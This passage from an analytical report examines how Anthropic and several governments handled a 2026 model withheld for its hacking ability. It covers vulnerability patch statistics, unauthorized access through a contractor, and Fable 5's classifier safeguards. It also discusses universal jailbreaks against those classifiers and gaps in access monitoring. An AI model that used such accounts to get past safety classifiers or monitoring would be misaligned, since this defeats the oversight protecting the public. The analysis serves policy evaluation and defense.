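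A commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had spent weeks asking a private American company for permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure. It called for the Commission's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking ability itself instead of relying on what developers report.

### Was official concern evidence of danger?

Supporters of Anthropic could point out that finance ministers, central bankers and security agencies in several countries took the warning seriously, though sceptics could answer that these officials had mostly heard the same account from Anthropic.

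How much the officials' concern adds to Anthropic's own account depends on what they had seen for themselves. If they were only reacting to that account, their concern doesn't make it more likely to be true, however many of them shared it. An official who had seen the evidence first-hand would be a much better source.

| Government | What officials could go on in April and May 2026 | Did they test the model? |
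|---|---|---|
| Canada | Anthropic's documents and briefings, and advice from Canada's own security agencies | No known test before Canada got access on 2 June |
| United States | Talks with Anthropic before the launch, use by some agencies, and tests at the Commerce Department | Yes, but without publishing the results |
| United Kingdom | Tests by the AI Security Institute | Yes, with published results |
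| Germany | Conversations between its cybersecurity agency and the developers | No, as of 11 April |
| European Union | Talks with Anthropic and analysis by the AI Office | No, because it had no access |

On this basis, the British letter deserves far more weight than the rest. According to Vickers (2026), in *Mythos And AI Hacking*, the institute's report was the only independent assessment of the model published by mid-May. The institute depended on Anthropic for access, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But it also published the limits of its tests, which an eager promoter would have left out.

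Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU's AI Office, told a hearing that "in our analysis of the model" her office had seen significant capabilities, although it had never had access to the model. Regulators without access can check a company's documents for contradictions, but they can't verify the test results in them.

The Treasury meeting is hard to interpret. Bessent and Powell may have known about government tests or intelligence that the public did not. But many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easy to arrange, and officials would have been right to call it whether they thought the chance of serious trouble was 10% or 90%.

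Financial regulators knew the state of their own countries' defences better than Anthropic did. The danger depends on how weak the targets are as well as how strong the model is, and banks and governments run a lot of old software. Vickers cites a British government review which found that outdated technology made up 28% of systems in central government departments in 2024, and between 10% and 50% in the trusts that run public hospitals. Concern based on these figures is evidence, independent of Anthropic, that a capable attacker could do a lot of damage, though it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was that capable.

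### What could governments legally have done?

Solomon could not have ordered or reversed the decision he praised, because Canada had no AI law that let a minister approve or stop a model's release. The earlier AI bill had failed, and the pending cybersecurity bill would not have helped Canada get access to a model.

Britain was in much the same position, despite its testing institute. Its own cybersecurity bill mainly covers companies that run other organisations' computer systems, and requires them to guard against attacks and report breaches quickly. Joyce Hakmeh of the research institute Chatham House told Vickers that governments were "basically expecting the AI developer to police its own products". The institute could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic allowed it to, but in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety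 review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The EU had the most detailed rules but could not yet enforce them. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS had little doubt that Mythos Preview qualified. Anthropic had also signed the Act's accompanying code of practice, which requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment two weeks before putting such a model on the EU market. The developer may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

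Those duties apply when a company brings a model to the European market, and Anthropic had decided not to sell this one. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act applied to a model that was unavailable in Europe but could be used to attack computers there. An exemption for research and testing before sale might also have protected Anthropic. The Commission could not fine developers of such models until 2 August 2026. It could then fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover, which would be $900 million at Anthropic's April revenue rate of $30 billion a year.

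California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was in force. It requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 18 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its April rate.

The US federal government relied on agreements with developers. The Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but no law had established it. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported on 5 May that three more developers had agreed to let the centre examine their models before release.

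Informal pressure also mattered. When the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, the company told Axios that it was in "collaborative conversations with the government" about including more parties. Anthropic could hardly ignore the administration, since the two were in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

The June export control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the American government also had a formal power, which it had not used in April. The directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug*, gave no specific details of the security concern. Canada and the EU had no comparable power to make Anthropic share a model with them.

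## What happened to the defenders' head start?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The defenders found flaws very quickly but fixed them slowly, especially in open-source software. Many of the reported flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic began selling a related model to the public on 9 June 2026. By the autumn, criminals and governments were using AI to break into organisations around the world, though it is unclear which models they used.

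### What did the partners find?

Anthropic had promised to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days, and did so after 45. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, or about 200 each. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account.

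Outsiders could not check most of these findings, because companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. Patches are easier to observe. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to "continue trending larger for some time". A company has little reason to issue a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist, so patch counts are better evidence than counts of findings. But they don't show which model found the flaws, and some partners were using several models.

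Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the most detail. It announced in *The zero-days are numbered* on 21 April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Its earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, three Mozilla engineers rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

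Mozilla generally rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes, without building an exploit, so a high rating did not mean that an attacker could take over someone's computer. The model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox using a method that had worked for human researchers, but failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 also overstates how much of the improvement came from the model. Between the two projects, Mozilla built a much better harness, and it credited the results to better techniques as well as better models. With that harness, even Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown flaws.

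Mozilla concluded that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders could win "decisively". This is plausible for Firefox, which has a large professional team and updates itself on most users' computers. Few open-source projects have either advantage.

### Why were so few flaws repaired?

For open-source software, Anthropic published a running count of its reports and the resulting patches. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle copied the totals to a security mailing list, in Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects, and it knew of patches for 97 of them:

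97 ÷ 1,596 ≈ 6%.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculated the same share and added that less than 1% of everything found had been fixed. The second figure is misleading because it compares the 10,000 flaws that partners found, mostly in their own code, with 97 patches for open-source software, a count that leaves out the partners' own repairs. Mozilla alone had fixed almost three times that many flaws in a single version of Firefox.

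Even the 6% probably understates the maintainers' progress. Anthropic generally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic could easily miss those patches. Nobody at Anthropic or its contractors had checked 1,129 of the reports, or about 71%. Anthropic sent these because maintainers had asked for them directly. Some of the flaws they described were presumably not real and would never need a patch.

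Maintainers also seem to have started with the worst flaws. They had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws (14%), which leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports (2%).

The low share still shows that repair, not discovery, was holding defenders back. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

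Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. Anthropic said that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Since those customers did not need Mythos Preview, open-source projects were probably short of people to review reports and approve changes. A more powerful model for finding flaws would have done little to fix that shortage.

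Bruce Schneier responded to the update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data" that he didn't understand. The 90-day limit and the overloaded maintainers offer an innocent explanation. But his complaint that Anthropic was asking people to trust it was fair, because nobody else could inspect most of the findings.

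The early date became a weaker excuse over the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck re-examined the records nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic now counted 26,153 possible flaws, about a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. Its dashboard showed 421 patches, but its more detailed list marked only 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity could not reconcile the numbers and wondered whether anyone had reviewed the list properly.

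Even the higher count of patches leaves a large backlog. If all 421 patches and all 245 withdrawals concerned the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 930 of those flaws, or 58%, would still have had no known patch after about 90 days. The true share was probably higher, since some of the patches must have been for later reports, though unannounced repairs would reduce it.

The backlog was less dangerous than its size suggests. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude considered 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases saved the maintainers some work, but they also show that other people could find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were queued, and attackers might have found some too.

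Users were also slow to install patches. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon data cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). With the two weeks that maintainers needed to write a patch, the total was about 57 days. By this rough estimate, a typical company would have closed a flaw reported on 7 April by early June, and one reported on 22 May by mid-July.

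Attackers can move much faster. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit for a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure. A company that installs the patch after 43 days is exposed for more than a hundred times as long as that attacker needed.

### Who got in without permission?

While the partners were looking for flaws, a few people outside the programme were also using the model. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's 21 April report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity.

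*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier breach at another company, and guessed where Anthropic was hosting the model. The weakness was therefore in the control of accounts and suppliers, and the group did not need an advanced exploit.

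Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Limiting access to a few companies can still give it to many people, and a small risk from each person adds up. In a hypothetical group of 5,000 people, each with a one-in-5,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

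Lindner also thought that if people on a random forum could get access, China already had it. The worry is reasonable because China's government has professional spies, but Lindner offered no direct evidence.

The incident exposed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, which looked for suspicious hacking. The group used the model for ordinary tasks, which gave the monitors little to detect, and still had access two weeks after the launch. An actual attacker would have been easier to notice. But Anthropic did not block partners' flagged requests, so an attacker using a partner's account might have had time to do damage before anyone intervened.

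Restricted access could therefore reduce the number of attackers able to use the model, but not reliably keep out a determined one.

### Did the June release contradict the April warning?

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, for existing Glasswing partners, came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Both cost $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million it produced, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

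Fable 5's main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and admitted that they would flag some harmless requests, but expected them to intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions.

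The release gave critics an obvious argument, because Anthropic was now selling the public the kind of model it had withheld only two months earlier. The timing gave them another, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, as *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 "very much due to us feeling more confident" in its safeguards.

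Anthropic's defenders could answer that it was doing what it had promised. In April it had said it hoped to sell models of this class once it could make them safe, a condition that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentions. Anthropic also described the new classifiers as an extension of ones it already ran on other models, which roughly fits its plan to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first.

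The defenders have the better case about what Anthropic sold. The public could buy the new model's skill at programming, writing and science, but for hacking it got Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers.

It was less certain that the safeguards would stop someone who did try. Anthropic had offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and testers had not found one in more than 1,000 hours. But the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

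The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's 2 June announcement that it was extending Glasswing. Anthropic wrote there that a public release would need strong safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

The final test results may have arrived during that week, or Anthropic may have decided that somewhat weaker safeguards were enough. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic published no standard in April. If it had named a test that the safeguards had to pass, such as a set number of hours without a successful jailbreak, the June release would have been much easier to defend.

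The launch also gave some support to the theory that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company included Fable 5 in its monthly plans for only two weeks and said it would restore the model to them "when sufficient capacity allows". The two-week limit did not apply to customers who paid by the token.

### Hidden limits, a government order and wider access

In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. It made an exception for its limits on help with developing advanced language models, which it kept secret until critics objected.

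The limits affected very few requests, but keeping them secret did wider damage because it made any test of the model unreliable. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was weak or Anthropic had weakened it. Anthropic was also relying on outside tests to show that its safeguards worked. After it reversed the decision to hide the limits, users could see when one applied, but they still got the same reduced help.

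The US government's order shut down both new models within days of the launch. This also hurt the defenders, because Mythos 5 was supposed to replace the model they were using. Only partners who still had Mythos Preview could carry on.

Anthropic later restored both models, but the notice of their return on its launch page includes no terms. By 21 August, the company was again offering Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills to more defenders.

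In September, Anthropic loosened the safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity questions. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

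A 60% fall in interventions could mean that the classifiers had got better at recognising harmless requests, or that they were letting more dangerous ones through. Anthropic had a commercial reason to reduce interventions either way. To tell which had happened, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the classifiers missed before and after the change.

The three levels of access that Anthropic introduced on 6 October dealt with part of this problem. Security professionals who qualified could use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocked requests. A company can justify stricter filters for the public if people with a legitimate need can get access another way. But the arrangement relied on controlling accounts, as the April programme had.

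### Did attackers catch up?

By autumn, attackers were clearly using AI on a large scale. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free tool that can use any large language model to automate several stages of a break-in (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The Chinese engineer who had published it in August denied responsibility for the crimes people committed with it. He removed it in October, but copies remained available.

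The Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted parts of the alert. Attackers with little technical skill had used Artex to run complex operations against many targets at once, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 copies of the tool's control panel exposed on the internet.

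This supports Anthropic's prediction that AI would give unskilled people the abilities of skilled hackers. It also supports the sceptics who said that the harness matters as much as the model. If Artex works well with ordinary public models, withholding one exceptional model could not have prevented these attacks.

Larger incidents also occurred, though AI's role in them was harder to establish. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports that attacks hit hundreds of companies and institutions in what became known as "Black October". North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest such theft in history. In November, news reports revealed that intruders had used a software vulnerability to get into the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, and that others had breached systems at the CIA and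 the FBI.

On 5 December, PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reported that American officials suspected China-affiliated hackers using AI were behind the hacks. That is the most direct official link between AI and a major breach that autumn, but it doesn't establish how capable the AI was. An attacker can use a language model to write a convincing email or to find an unknown flaw, and only the second use would be closely relevant to Anthropic's warning.

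Other disruptions were probably not attacks. In mid-November, Microsoft 365 failed for nearly 24 hours, American air traffic stopped for more than four hours, and customers of two large banks could not reach their accounts. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these outages to Artex. James Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* that the apparent cause was the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

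That explanation fits some of the outages better than others. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in a July update, but the US transportation secretary blamed the aviation shutdown on a contractor replacing copper wiring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Where hurried patches were to blame, they did harm that Anthropic had left out of its April argument. A longer head start would have given companies more time to test their patches.

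Lichtenberg also reported that the public catalogue of software flaws gained 89,849 entries in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But the number of flaws that needed urgent attention, because attackers were already using them or probably soon would, had not grown much. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

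### Why did both sides feel vindicated?

People on both sides of the April argument could explain nearly everything that followed.

| What happened | If Anthropic's warning was right | If it was exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| No obvious wave of disasters followed in the spring | Attackers lacked a comparable model while defenders were patching | There was little danger in the first place |
| Attackers made wide use of AI from August | The ability spread within months, as Anthropic had predicted | Ordinary models and a good harness were enough, so withholding one model achieved little |
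| Recorded flaws more than doubled, but urgent ones barely increased | Defenders found most of the flaws before attackers could use them | Most of the flaws were never going to matter |

The quiet spring is weak evidence because a successful precaution and an unnecessary one look the same from outside, as they did with GPT-2. The autumn attacks are not much better evidence, because they would count in Anthropic's favour only if the attackers used abilities that public models lacked in April.

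Investigators could help by publishing which models the attackers used and whether the flaws they exploited were new. Researchers could also compare the number of break-ins at the 150 or so organisations that joined in June with the number at power companies, hospitals and suppliers of about the same size that were still waiting to join. The June group would be more suitable for this than the first partners, which included companies such as Google and Apple that already had some of the best security teams in the world. However, outsiders could not make the comparison because Anthropic did not publish the full list of members.
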